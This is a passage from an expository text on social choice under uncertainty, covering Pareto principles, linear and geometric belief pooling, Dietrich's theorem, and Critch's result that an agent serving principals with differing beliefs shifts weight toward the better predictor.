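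But letting people bet is different from judging that the bet makes things better. Mongin separates ex ante Pareto from the principle that a unanimous decision is legitimate. Voters may unanimously elect a candidate for tactical reasons although many of them prefer someone else. The result is legitimate, but ex ante Pareto does not apply because the voters' preferences differ. The freedom to bet falls under the legitimacy principle. It gives a planner a reason not to interfere with the pillow bet, whereas ex ante Pareto would require the planner to rank the bet above no bet, and to arrange it if the planner had the choice.

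Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that society cannot justify a duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't argue that anyone should stop it. In their example, each gentleman values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, so he agrees to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six. The total is −4 whoever wins. Consent is therefore a reason to leave people free to do what they arrange between themselves, but it gives less support to the choice a partnership with only one field to sow has to make for both owners.

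### When an outcome is itself a gamble

Hild and colleagues criticize the ex post alternative instead. The case against h assumes that 20 and −25 are the values of outcomes, but real descriptions of outcomes always leave something uncertain. *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild 2001) describes a utility at one level of analysis as a compound of beliefs and utilities at another. A board of directors may treat "owning a factory in Europe" as an outcome, but once they consider exchange rates, it becomes a prospect.

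In an example from Hild and colleagues, Alice and Bob must jointly decide whether to have dessert. Going without is worth 0 to both. The menu gives no further details, and they expect dessert to be worth 8 to Alice and 4 to Bob. They aggregate ex post, by averaging their probabilities and adding their utilities. The table describes the dessert at three levels of detail.

| | Alice: chance, value | Bob: chance, value | Average chance | Sum of values |
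|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | 1, 8 | 1, 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Ice cream | ¼, −16 | ¾, 16 | ½ | 0 |
| Pie | ¾, 16 | ¼, −32 | ½ | −16 |
| Chocolate ice cream | ⅛, 68 | ½, −136 | 5/16 | −68 |
| Vanilla ice cream | ⅛, −100 | ¼, 320 | 3/16 | 220 |

If they treat dessert as a single outcome, its total is 12 and they order it. If they distinguish ice cream from pie, the total is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−16) = −8, so they decline. If they also distinguish the two flavours of ice cream, the total is 5/16 × (−68) + 3/16 × 220 + ½ × (−16) = 12, and they order it again. Each person's three descriptions are consistent with one another, and Alice always values dessert at 8 and Bob at 4. Hild and colleagues prove that such reversals can continue without end as the description gets finer, while the weighted sum of expectations stays at 12. *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, also by Hild, shows that every Pareto-optimal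 ex post rule has this instability.

The reversals happen because a whole that treats something as an outcome adds up the values its components expect from it, each calculated with that component's own probabilities. This is ex ante aggregation on a smaller scale. In the first row of the table, Alice's 8 depends mostly on pie and Bob's 4 on ice cream, so the total of 12 hides a spurious agreement.

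Dividing a state more finely can reverse even the verdict on h. Suppose state 1 divides into 1a and 1b, and h is worth 20 to A in both. To B it is worth 200 in 1a and −50 in 1b. Given state 1, A thinks 1a has a 90% chance and B thinks it has a 10% chance, so B still expects −25 from state 1. Their average probabilities are 29% for 1a, 21% for 1b and 50% for state 2. The total value of h is now 220 in 1a, −30 in 1b and −5 in state 2, which averages 55. The whole should apparently accept h, although it was certain to lose 5 before state 1 was divided.

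Mongin finds this line of criticism powerful, and Mongin and Pivato suggest that it may be a reason to prefer ex ante Pareto despite its faults. Hild and colleagues concede that the flipping stops once the description reaches ultimate states, which settle everything that anyone cares about. Broome defines outcomes this way, as complete histories of the world. Hild and colleagues reply that nobody can apply a rule to complete histories, so this solution works only in principle. They don't conclude in favor of ex ante aggregation, because the impossibility theorem is still an obstacle to it.

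Stability alone is also a weak reason to prefer a rule. A rule that always copied Alice would never flip either. The ex ante total stays at 12 only because it does not reflect the discovery that Alice and Bob are hoping for different desserts.

In practice the whole may not need complete histories. If Alice and Bob agreed on the odds of chocolate and vanilla given ice cream, dividing ice cream into flavours would leave the total unchanged, because the order of adding and averaging doesn't matter when the probabilities are the same. A description is therefore detailed enough once the components agree about the odds of whatever it leaves unspecified. If the two states in h already cover everything that A and B disagree about, the loss of 5 is real. It is hard to know when a description has reached that point, since a disagreement about some further detail could always reverse the choice again.

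## Narrower unanimity rules and ways to pool beliefs

If unanimity can't be trusted when it depends on conflicting beliefs, the whole could follow its components only where their beliefs agree. Gilboa and colleagues proposed this in 2004, in the paper that contains the duel example. They call a prospect a *lottery* if all components give the same probabilities to its possible results. Mara and Jonas disagree about the chance of rain but not about coins, so for them a contract that pays if a coin lands heads is a lottery, but one that pays if it rains isn't. Under *restricted Pareto*, the whole must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every component is. The condition doesn't apply to the duel or to the bet h, since both depend on an event whose probability the components disagree about.

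Gilboa and colleagues assume that the components and the whole all maximise subjective expected utility, and that any event can be divided as finely as one likes. They proved that restricted Pareto then holds exactly when

W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + c and q = b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ,

where c is a constant, q and pᵢ are the probabilities of the whole and of component i, and the numbers bᵢ sum to 1. The first equation is Harsanyi's weighted sum, which is no surprise, because these lotteries work just like his. The second is a linear pool, and it is odd that it should follow at all, since the condition only concerns events on which everybody agrees.

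A coin explains how it follows. Suppose Mara gives two events, E and F, a probability of ¾ each, and Jonas gives each of them ¼. Toss a coin that everyone considers fair and unrelated to either event, and let G be the event "heads and E happens, or tails and F doesn't". Mara gives G a probability of ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½, and Jonas gives it ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = ½. A prize for G and the same prize for not-G are therefore lotteries, and both owners are indifferent between them. The partnership must be indifferent too, so

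½q(E) + ½(1 − q(F)) = ½,

which means that q(E) = q(F). The partnership's probability for an event can therefore depend only on what Mara's and Jonas's probabilities for it are. Biased coins mix two events in any proportion, and the partnership's probability for the mixture has to be the same mixture of its probabilities for the two events. Only a linear function behaves like this.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights on the owners' utilities or on their forecasts, and the two sets need not match. Suppose the partnership counts Jonas's utility double, as before, and gives equal weight to the owners' forecasts of ¾ and ¼. It then puts the chance of a wet season at ½ and sows beans, which are worth 20 against 18 for barley. If it gave Mara's forecast a weight of 0.9, it would put the chance at 0.7 and sow barley, which would be worth 18.8 against 18.4 for beans. The condition as stated allows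 negative weights, though stronger versions exclude them.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, adds axioms that settle the weights. The resulting rule adds up utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, as Peitler and Schlag do, and takes the unweighted average of the beliefs. The main axiom says that if a group is indifferent between two prospects and a newcomer joins, the newcomer's preference decides, provided that the newcomer and the group agree on the relevant probabilities. Brandl shows with two experts why the proviso is needed. The first expert gives state 1 a probability of 90% and the second gives it 10%. Prospect f leads to x in state 1 and y in state 2, while g leads to z in both. The utilities of x, y and z are 1, 0 and 0.9 for the first expert and 0, 1 and 0.8 for the second. The first expert is indifferent, since both prospects have an expected utility of 0.9,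 and the second prefers f, with 0.9 against 0.8 for g. But with averaged beliefs and added utilities, f is worth 1 and g is worth 1.7, so the two experts together prefer g.

### Agreement that comes from private information

Components can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2019) imagine a card drawn from a deck with a single joker. A and B can bet together either on a suit card or on the joker, splitting any winnings equally. A then privately learns that the card isn't black, and B privately learns that it isn't red.

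| | s₁: red suit | s₂: joker | s₃: black suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting beliefs | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| A, after learning {s₁, s₂} | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B, after learning {s₂, s₃} | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

A and B both put the chance of a suit card at 96%, so both bets are lotteries, and both components prefer to bet on a suit card. A whole that follows their agreement on lotteries must prefer it too. But a card that is neither black nor red must be the joker. Every linear pool still gives the joker a 4% chance, whatever the weights, because A and B both give it 4%. Mongin and Pivato call this problem complementary ignorance.

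A defender of linear pooling could reply that the whole should average the beliefs A and B held before they learned anything, and then update. Mongin and Pivato answer that anyone able to do this has already worked out from the zeros that the card is the joker, so the averaging adds nothing. They also doubt that beliefs divide neatly into those held before and after the evidence, since nearly all beliefs that matter in practice already reflect some information. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, also argue that a planner who knows the components' beliefs well enough to apply restricted Pareto knows enough to combine their information.

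### Updating first or pooling first

Linear pooling causes problems even with evidence that everybody sees. Suppose A gives an event a probability of 0.9, B gives it 0.1, and the pool gives them equal weight. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the event is true as if it is false. This evidence doubles each person's odds on the event (its probability divided by the probability that it is false), from 9 to 18 for A and from 1/9 to 2/9 for B.

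| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.947 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.182 |
| Linear pool, pooled first | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Linear pool, updated first | – | 0.565 |
| Geometric pool, either order | 0.5 | 0.667 |

A linear pool with fixed weights therefore gives two different answers to the same question. The averages would match only if A's weight rose from 0.5 to about 0.63 when the evidence came in.

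A geometric pool multiplies probabilities instead of adding them:

q(s) = p₁(s)^b₁ × … × pₙ(s)^bₙ / Z,

where the exponents bᵢ are weights that sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities of all the states sum to 1. With equal weights, the pool's odds are the square root of A's odds times B's. Before the evidence, this is √(9 × 1/9) = 1. Afterwards it is √(18 × 2/9) = 2, exactly double, so the order of pooling and updating makes no difference.

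*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) uses a three-state version of the duel to show how the mismatch can affect a group's plans. The first gentleman would win in state 1. The second would win in state 2, where he is stronger, and in state 3, where he has the better weapon. Each values winning at 1, but the first values losing at −5, while the second, who is reckless, values it at 0. With equal weights, the group values a win for the first at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2. Not fighting is worth 0. Everyone then learns that the second gentleman does not have the better weapon, which rules out state 3.

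| | Probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 | Value of duel | Probabilities of states 1, 2 after the news | Value of duel after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group, linear pool | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric pool | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.01 |

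Before the news, the group with the linear pool would approve a plan to fight only if there turns out to be no better weapon, since that plan is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.05. When the condition is met, it values the duel at −0.19 and calls it off. The group with the geometric pool also approves the plan, but carries it out. Dietrich points out that a group that uses the linear pool can't keep to its plans, and that others can exploit it by offering a series of bets that together guarantee it a loss. Letting the weights depend on the components' current beliefs and values doesn't solve this problem, unless one component's beliefs get all the weight.

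### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich asked which rules avoid the problem altogether. A rule here takes any set of expected-utility preferences for the components and returns expected-utility preferences for the whole. He imposed three conditions:

1. *Dynamic rationality*: when all components learn that an event has happened, the whole's new preferences are its old ones, updated on that event by Bayes' rule.
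2. *Minimal Pareto*: if all components have the same probabilities for every event, and all are indifferent between two prospects, the whole is indifferent too.
3. *Continuity*: if the components' preferences get closer and closer to some limit, the whole's preferences approach those it would have at that limit.

Suppose there are at least three states, and at least one state always has positive probability for every component. Dietrich proved that, when the components' utilities are fixed, a rule meets the conditions if and only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a geometric pool. He calls such rules linear-geometric. If utilities can vary as well as beliefs, the weights may depend on the utilities but not on the components' beliefs. This version also assumes that each component has some concern of its own. With only one state there is nothing to pool, and the theorem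 reduces to Harsanyi's.

Most of the proof about beliefs is short. Suppose everyone learns that the true state is either s or t. By dynamic rationality, this news can't change the whole's odds between s and t, and afterwards those odds can depend only on the components' odds between s and t. So there is a function f that turns the components' odds into the whole's. The odds of s against t, times the odds of t against r, equal the odds of s against r, so f(xy) = f(x)f(y). The continuous functions with this property are products of powers. The exponents must sum to 1, because otherwise the whole would not hold a belief that all the components share.

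The chain requires three states. With only two, learning an event reveals which state is true, so even a linear pool updates correctly. My earlier example of 0.9 and 0.1 had two states, but the evidence there only made one of them more likely, as a radio forecast does for rain. Statisticians would call this kind of evidence a likelihood.

Dietrich deliberately made minimal Pareto much weaker than restricted Pareto. Two people may both be confident, for example, that leaving a trade bloc would harm their economy. One thinks the government's advisers said so and that advisers tell the truth. The other thinks the advisers denied it and are usually wrong. They agree on the probability of harm only because their disagreements about the advisers cancel out. Dietrich calls such agreement *indirectly spurious*, and complementary ignorance is one form of it. Minimal Pareto avoids relying on such agreement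 because it applies only when the components agree about everything, including the advisers.

### What geometric pooling costs

A geometric pool can depart from a probability that everyone accepts. Suppose A's probabilities for three states are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and B's are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The square roots of the products are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum, 0.9, gives state 1 a pooled probability of 5/9, or about 56%, although A and B both assign it 50%. If states 2 and 3 were merged into one, the pooled probability of state 1 would be 50%. A linear pool gives 50% in both cases, and this stability is the main argument for it.

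Dietrich replies that an ideal agent works with the finest possible description of the states, so the question of merging states doesn't arise. For real groups, he concedes that stability matters, but he argues that people's own probabilities also shift when someone points out a distinction they had overlooked, which shifts a linear pool too. That seems true of people, but it doesn't help defend the 56% when A and B have considered all three states and still say 50%.

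The sensitivity to detail sometimes helps. Suppose Mara and Jonas both start with a probability of ½ for a wet season, and each privately hears a different forecaster predict rain. The forecasters err independently, and each prediction favours rain by 2 to 1. Mara and Jonas each raise their probability to ⅔, and both kinds of pool also give ⅔. Someone who had heard both forecasts would give rain a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1). But if the states also record what each forecaster predicted, Mara and Jonas have each ruled out every state in which their own forecaster predicted a dry season. A geometric pool gives no probability to a state that any component with positive weight has ruled out. This leaves only the states in which both forecasters predicted rain, and the geometric pool then gives rain a probability of 0.8, while a linear pool still gives ⅔. In the same way, a geometric pool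 of A's and B's beliefs about the card gives the joker a probability of 1.

Dietrich proved that this holds in general. If every component's beliefs have positive weight, linear-geometric rules also respond correctly when only one component learns that an event has happened. The drawback is that any component that wrongly rules out a state removes it for all the others.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare linear and geometric pools in neural networks. They model the parts of a network as probability distributions over outputs, and define a part's utility for an output as the logarithm of the probability the part gives it. Many networks add up scores for each output and then convert the totals into probabilities, which amounts to geometric pooling. A part is better off if its expected utility is higher under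 the pool than under its own distribution. Lee and colleagues proved that a linear pool can never make some parts better off without making others worse off, whereas a geometric pool can make all of them better off, but only if there are at least three outputs.

For example, suppose one part has probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for three outcomes, and another has 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07. The geometric pool is about 0.908, 0.046 and 0.046, and it raises each part's expected utility from −0.386 to −0.381, while the linear pool lowers it to −0.403. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking one part at random and letting it decide, which can be bad for the others. In their model, a part's probabilities are also its goals, so the result doesn't show which pool is better for components whose beliefs and values are separate.

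### Agreements that survive a change of beliefs

Restricted Pareto and minimal Pareto both depend on shared probabilities. The *common-taste Pareto* principle of Danan and colleagues (2016) depends instead on shared tastes, and applies only to prospects whose possible outcomes all the components rank the same way. In Bewley's model, where each component has a set of plausible distributions, this principle requires the whole to maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Each of the whole's distributions must also be an average of distributions that the components find plausible. In the global warming example, with ranges of 10–50% and 40–60%, the European Commission could use any probabilities from 10% to 60%, whereas full ex ante Pareto confined it to 40–50%.

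In their 2014 paper on the fruit trade and the oil bet, Gilboa and colleagues proposed a different rule. One prospect *no-betting-Pareto dominates* another if every component affected by the choice prefers it, and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The components don't have to hold that belief. In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million invested if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 0.3 but is willing to supply the million for half the profit. They disagree about the odds, so restricted Pareto doesn't apply. But both would want the deal at any shared probability above one in six, so it counts as an improvement.

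Of the two bets from the discussion of spurious unanimity, g passes this test and h fails, because no shared belief supports h. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a prospect everyone prefers fails the test only if some weighted sum of utilities is lower under it than under the alternative in every state. For h, equal weights give such a sum. But the principle only identifies certain improvements. It doesn't determine what the whole should believe, or how it should choose when the components disagree.

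### Leaving the whole's beliefs open

Pivato and Tchouante object to deriving utilities and beliefs from one theorem. How much each component's interests should count is an ethical question, unlike how likely it is to rain, so they would rather answer the two separately.

Mongin and Pivato's proposal already allows this. They divide the uncertainty into two sources, such as a roulette wheel and the weather. The whole must follow its components' unanimous preferences only when the weather is fixed and the prospects depend on the wheel alone. If everyone, including the whole, also maximises subjective expected utility, then everyone has the same probabilities for the wheel, and the whole maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Its probabilities for the weather need not be related to its components'. Requiring it to follow unanimous preferences about prospects that depend on the weather as well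 would bring back the impossibility. Mongin and Pivato also describe an alternative that keeps ex ante Pareto in full and lets the whole's ranking of outcomes vary with the weather, but it remains open to spurious unanimity.

The proposal assumes that there is a wheel, but Pivato and Tchouante use the weather itself instead. Suppose an instrument measures the season's rainfall to many decimal places. Mara and Jonas disagree about how much rain will fall, but as long as each spreads their probability smoothly over the possible amounts, both will put the chance that the fifth decimal is even at very nearly ½, and the chance for the sixth nearer still. Henri Poincaré used the same idea in 1912 to explain why people who know nothing about the mechanics of a roulette wheel agree on its odds. Pivato and Tchouante call this *almost-objective uncertainty*. They require only that the whole never go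 against unanimous preferences about prospects that depend on later and later digits. This requirement is enough to give a weighted sum of utilities, and it doesn't restrict the whole's beliefs. Private information can't produce this sort of agreement, because ordinary news about the rainfall doesn't change the odds for the late digits.

*Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (Pivato, 2022) reached a similar result earlier by counting only the unanimous preferences that persist as the components receive an endless stream of information.

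Under any of these principles, a partnership could put the chance of rain at 5% even if Mara and Jonas both put it at 70%. Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate principle for beliefs, which covers prospects with just two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. If every component has a single probability distribution, this principle again leads to a linear pool. It also gives the wrong answer in the card example, because the bets on the joker and on a suit card have just two outcomes each. But a planner who suspects that the components have private information can drop this principle and keep the weighted sum.

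### When the components reserve judgment

Components with several plausible distributions often can't rank two options, and the usual Pareto principles ignore them when that happens. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) treat this failure to rank as informative. Under their *Pareto\** principle, if no component ranks X at least as high as Y, the whole must not do so either.

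Pareto\* leads to an impossibility even when everyone has the same beliefs. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for state 1. A reform is worth 30 to Ann in state 1 and −70 in state 2, and the reverse to Bob. The status quo is worth 0 to both. At 80%, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob can't either, because he expects 10 at 20%. Under Pareto\*, the whole therefore can't rank the status quo at least as high either. Yet the reform loses 40 in total in either state, so a whole that weights them equally has to prefer the status quo. Ann and Bob agree only by relying on different parts of the range they share, which makes their agreement as spurious as the one on h.

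Kurata and Nakamura proved that if each component has some concern of its own, Pareto\* allows more than one component to have positive weight only if those components share exactly the same probability distribution. Otherwise, a single component's values determine everything.

They then restricted the principle to outcomes that all components rank the same way. Suppose both politicians value the reform at 30 in state 1 and −70 in state 2, so it beats the status quo only if state 1 is more than 70% likely. Ann puts that probability at 60–80% and Bob at 20–30%, so neither is ready to endorse the reform. Common-taste Pareto would still let the whole settle on 80%, which lies within the span of their beliefs, and adopt the reform. The restricted principle, Pareto\*, rules this out. It requires that, for any choice of one plausible distribution from each component, the whole's set contain some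 average of them. Here the whole must keep at least one probability between 30% and 60%.

Common-taste Pareto thus limits how far the whole's beliefs can spread, and its counterpart limits how much the whole can discard. Together they imply that if all components have the same set of plausible distributions, the whole must have that set too. This is sensible, but it means the whole may be as unable to decide as its components. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), a companion paper, applies the idea to lotteries with known probabilities.

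The table compares the principles, including how a whole that adopts each of them would bet on the card.

| Principle | Agreement that binds the whole | Utilities | Beliefs | Bet on the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Pareto | On prospects with agreed probabilities | Weighted sum | Linear pool | Suit card |
| Minimal Pareto, with Bayesian updating | When all beliefs are the same | Weighted sum | Geometric pool | Joker |
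| Common-taste Pareto | On outcomes that all rank alike | Weighted sum | Within the span of the components' beliefs | Suit card |
| No-betting Pareto | Where one shared belief would support it | Open | Open | Suit card |
| Objective or almost-objective uncertainty only | On a wheel, or on late digits | Weighted sum | Open | Open |
| Common-taste Pareto\* | On what nobody endorses, if all rank the outcomes alike | Weighted sum | Some average of every combination | Not the joker |

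Most of these principles also assume that one can distinguish a component's beliefs from its values. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists regard subjective probabilities as mere devices for representing choices. On that view, the oil bet is no different from the fruit trade. Dietrich notes that without state independence, choices don't reveal beliefs, so one can't tell from them whether an agreement is spurious. This could be a reason to trust unanimity even less, or to give up the notion of spurious agreement and return to ex ante Pareto in full.

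## Why the weights shift toward the better predictor

Most of the narrower rules give up part of ex ante Pareto so that the whole can have reasonable beliefs of its own. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, kept ex ante Pareto in full and showed that a machine acting for two people with different beliefs must then shift its priorities toward the values of whichever person predicts its observations better. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restated the theorem for anything that follows a policy, such as a robot or a corporation. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, then built a small agent that behaves as the theorem requires.

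Critch worked on this problem because two nations that cannot agree on how a shared AI system should weigh their interests may race to build separate ones. He hoped that better terms for sharing would make such a race less likely.

### Policies and observations

An observation is whatever an agent takes in at one step, and the agent's history is the list of its observations and actions so far. A policy specifies an action, or probabilities for choosing between actions, for every possible history. In a partially observable decision problem, the agent receives observations that depend on the state but never sees the state itself. Describing such a problem requires the probabilities with which actions change the state, the probability of each observation in each state, and a utility for each possible course of events.

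*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which an object is in one of two rooms and a sensor reports the correct room 85% of the time. An agent that starts at 50% for the left room moves to 85% after one report of "left" and to about 97% after two. The agent uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. An agent that doesn't know how its world works can use the same rule by treating the correct model of the world as one more hidden fact.

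In Critch's setting, each component has its own version of the decision problem. All versions have the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, so any policy for one is also a policy for the others. The versions can differ in everything else, so a single policy can have quite different expected results in two of them.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it acts. It can give the whole cake to either person or split it, so there are nine policies that don't randomise. These are six of them:

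| If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Split | Split | 20 | 20 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

The other three are worse for both people than the policy in the third row, which is a bet on the colour. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, but only 20 from a split. Ex ante Pareto therefore requires the robot to bet rather than always split. Critch and Russell compare the colour to a piece of trivia, such as whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not matter to any decision two people face, but if they bet $100 on it, it matters to whoever holds the money.

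No fixed weights lead the robot to carry out this bet. Suppose that, having seen the cake, it maximises r times Alice's utility plus 1 − r times Bob's. Giving everything to Alice scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Alice therefore gets the whole cake if r is above ⅔, Bob gets it if r is below ⅓, and they split it if r is in between. The colour doesn't affect any of these scores, so it can only matter as a way to break ties. At r = ⅔, splitting ties with giving everything to Alice, but Bob gets at most half the cake either way, so he still expects at most 20. At r = ⅓, splitting ties with giving everything to Bob, and Alice expects at most 20 for the same reason.

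The bet is also a clear case of spurious unanimity. A split produces a total of 40 and the bet produces 30, whatever the colour. No single probability for red would lead both people to prefer the bet. Anyone who rejected the bet h for that reason should reject this one. The theorem describes what full ex ante Pareto commits the whole to. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said he does not take it as advice on what to do.

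### How much disagreement a bet needs

If Alice and Bob have equal weights at the start, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises the sum of their expectations. Each colour contributes separately to that sum, so the best action for red depends only on what happens if the cake is red. Write p for Alice's probability of red and q for Bob's. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice, red contributes 30p to the sum, and if it splits the cake, red contributes 20p + 20q. Alice should get all of it when

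30p > 20p + 20q, which means p / q > 2.

The ratio p / q is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that two people gave to something that then happened. In the original case it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, well above 2. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the ratio would be 1.5, and the robot should split the cake whatever its colour. Both would agree, since the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them and the split is worth 20.

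The threshold is 2 because the second half of the cake is worth half as much as the first. If Bob's half goes to Alice, he loses 20 and she gains 10, so her probability has to be more than twice his to make up for the difference. If each half were worth 15, the threshold would be 1, and the whole cake would go to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, however small the difference.

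Small disagreements can also add up. Suppose the beliefs are 60/40 and the robot will first see a sample from another batch. Alice and Bob each treat the sample's colour as an independent draw with the same odds as the cake's. Alice gives a probability of 0.36 to the sample and the cake both being red, and Bob gives it 0.16. The ratio is 2.25, so Alice gets the whole cake if both are red. Bob gets it if both are green, and they split it if the colours differ. This policy gives each of them an expected utility of 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 they would get from always splitting.

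### From the cake to the general theorem

The general proof has three steps, and Critch says that it needs only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra.

The first step is to plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the expectations of Alice and Bob, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. The agent may also pick between policies at random at the start and then keep to the one it picked. A fair toss between the policies at (29, 18) and (27, 27), for example, gives (28, 22.5), the point halfway between them. Mixtures of this kind fill in the area between the points, so the achievable pairs of expectations form a convex polygon. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on its upper right edge. At any point on this edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the polygon without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives weights w_A and w_B for which the policy maximises

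w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B].

Here E_A is an expectation under Alice's beliefs, and U_A is her utility. The bet on the cake maximises this sum as long as neither person's weight is more than 4.5 times the other's. Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal. If one weight is zero, the policy is optimal only in the weaker sense that no other policy is better for both.

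The second step treats the weights, scaled to sum to 1, as probabilities. In an imaginary version of the problem, a hidden coin comes up "Alice" with probability w_A and "Bob" with probability w_B. The world then works as the named person believes, and only that person's utility counts. The agent never sees the coin. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum above, so the same policies are best in both problems. Serving two components with different beliefs thus becomes an ordinary decision problem with a single agent and one extra hidden fact.

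The third step applies Bayes' rule to the coin. An agent that follows an optimal policy for a single problem takes, after each history it might reach, the action with the highest expected utility given that history. After observations o and actions a, the probability that the coin came up "Alice" is proportional to w_A P_A(o | a), where P_A(o | a) is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to those observations if the agent took those actions. The agent must therefore choose the action x that maximises

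w_A P_A(o | a) E_A[U_A | o, a, x] + w_B P_B(o | a) E_B[U_B | o, a, x].

By the Pareto-optimal control theorem, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it maximises this expression after every possible history. The expectations depend on what the policy will do later, so one solves the problem backwards from the last step. The result extends to any number of components, with one term for each.

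A component's priority weight multiplies its expected utility. The weight begins at w_A or w_B, and at every step the agent multiplies it by the probability that the component gave to the latest observation. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so a component gains priority when it gave that observation a higher probability than the others did. Critch told Filan that such an agent in effect settles a small bet between its components at every time step. A component doesn't gain weight by predicting the agent's own actions, because P_A(o | a) takes those actions as given.

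The coin also explains why linear pooling earlier had to raise A's weight from 0.5 to about 0.63. A, who put the event at 0.9, gave the evidence a probability proportional to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. For B, who put the event at 0.1, the same calculation gives 1.1. A's new weight is therefore 1.9 / (1.9 + 1.1), or about 0.63. But under Critch's theorem, the extra weight goes to A's values as well as A's forecasts.

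That is odd, because Alice's skill at predicting colours has nothing to do with how much her enjoyment of cake should count. Critch calls the coin a fiction that ties a claim about how the world is to a claim about what one ought to pursue. He also speculates that a person who acted roughly this way for several outlooks might experience the shifting weights as finding the answer to a moral question. If so, the experience would be misleading, because the shift carries out a bargain and is not evidence of which utility function is right.

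The agent can maximise an expected utility without contradicting Mongin's theorem because the theorem assumes that outcomes have the same value in every state. In the imaginary problem, the value of giving Alice the cake depends on how the coin landed.

### When the weights stay fixed

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give the same probability to every observation. P_A(o | a) and P_B(o | a) are then equal, and dropping this common factor leaves

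w_A E[U_A | o, a, x] + w_B E[U_B | o, a, x] = E[w_A U_A + w_B U_B | o, a, x].

The agent maximises the expectation of one weighted sum with fixed weights, as Harsanyi's theorem prescribes. The weights also stay fixed if the components disagree only about things that do not affect what the agent sees. But the agent must then evaluate each component's interests using that component's own beliefs, so it does not simply follow Harsanyi's rule.

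When beliefs differ, fixed weights sometimes waste an opportunity that both components would have liked to take. Suppose Mara and Jonas, with starting weights of 1 and 2, hire a manager who will learn whether the season is wet or dry before sowing. Mara puts the chance of a wet season at ¾, and Jonas puts it at ¼. If the season turns out wet, their priority weights are ¾ and ½, as in the discussion of the impossibility theorem. Beans then score 10 and barley 7, so the manager sows beans. With fixed weights of 1 and 2, barley would win by 20 to 16. In a dry season, both methods choose beans.

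By their own beliefs, Mara expects 10 and Jonas expects 8 from the policy with shifting weights. From the policy with fixed weights, Mara expects 4 and Jonas expects 9.5. Jonas prefers the fixed-weight policy, which is also Pareto optimal. The same policy would follow from the theorem if Jonas had started with more than four times Mara's weight. A manager who keeps the weights fixed at 1 and 2 may therefore still choose a Pareto optimal policy, but treats Mara as though she had agreed to a much smaller share of the weight.

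### A robot on a frozen lake

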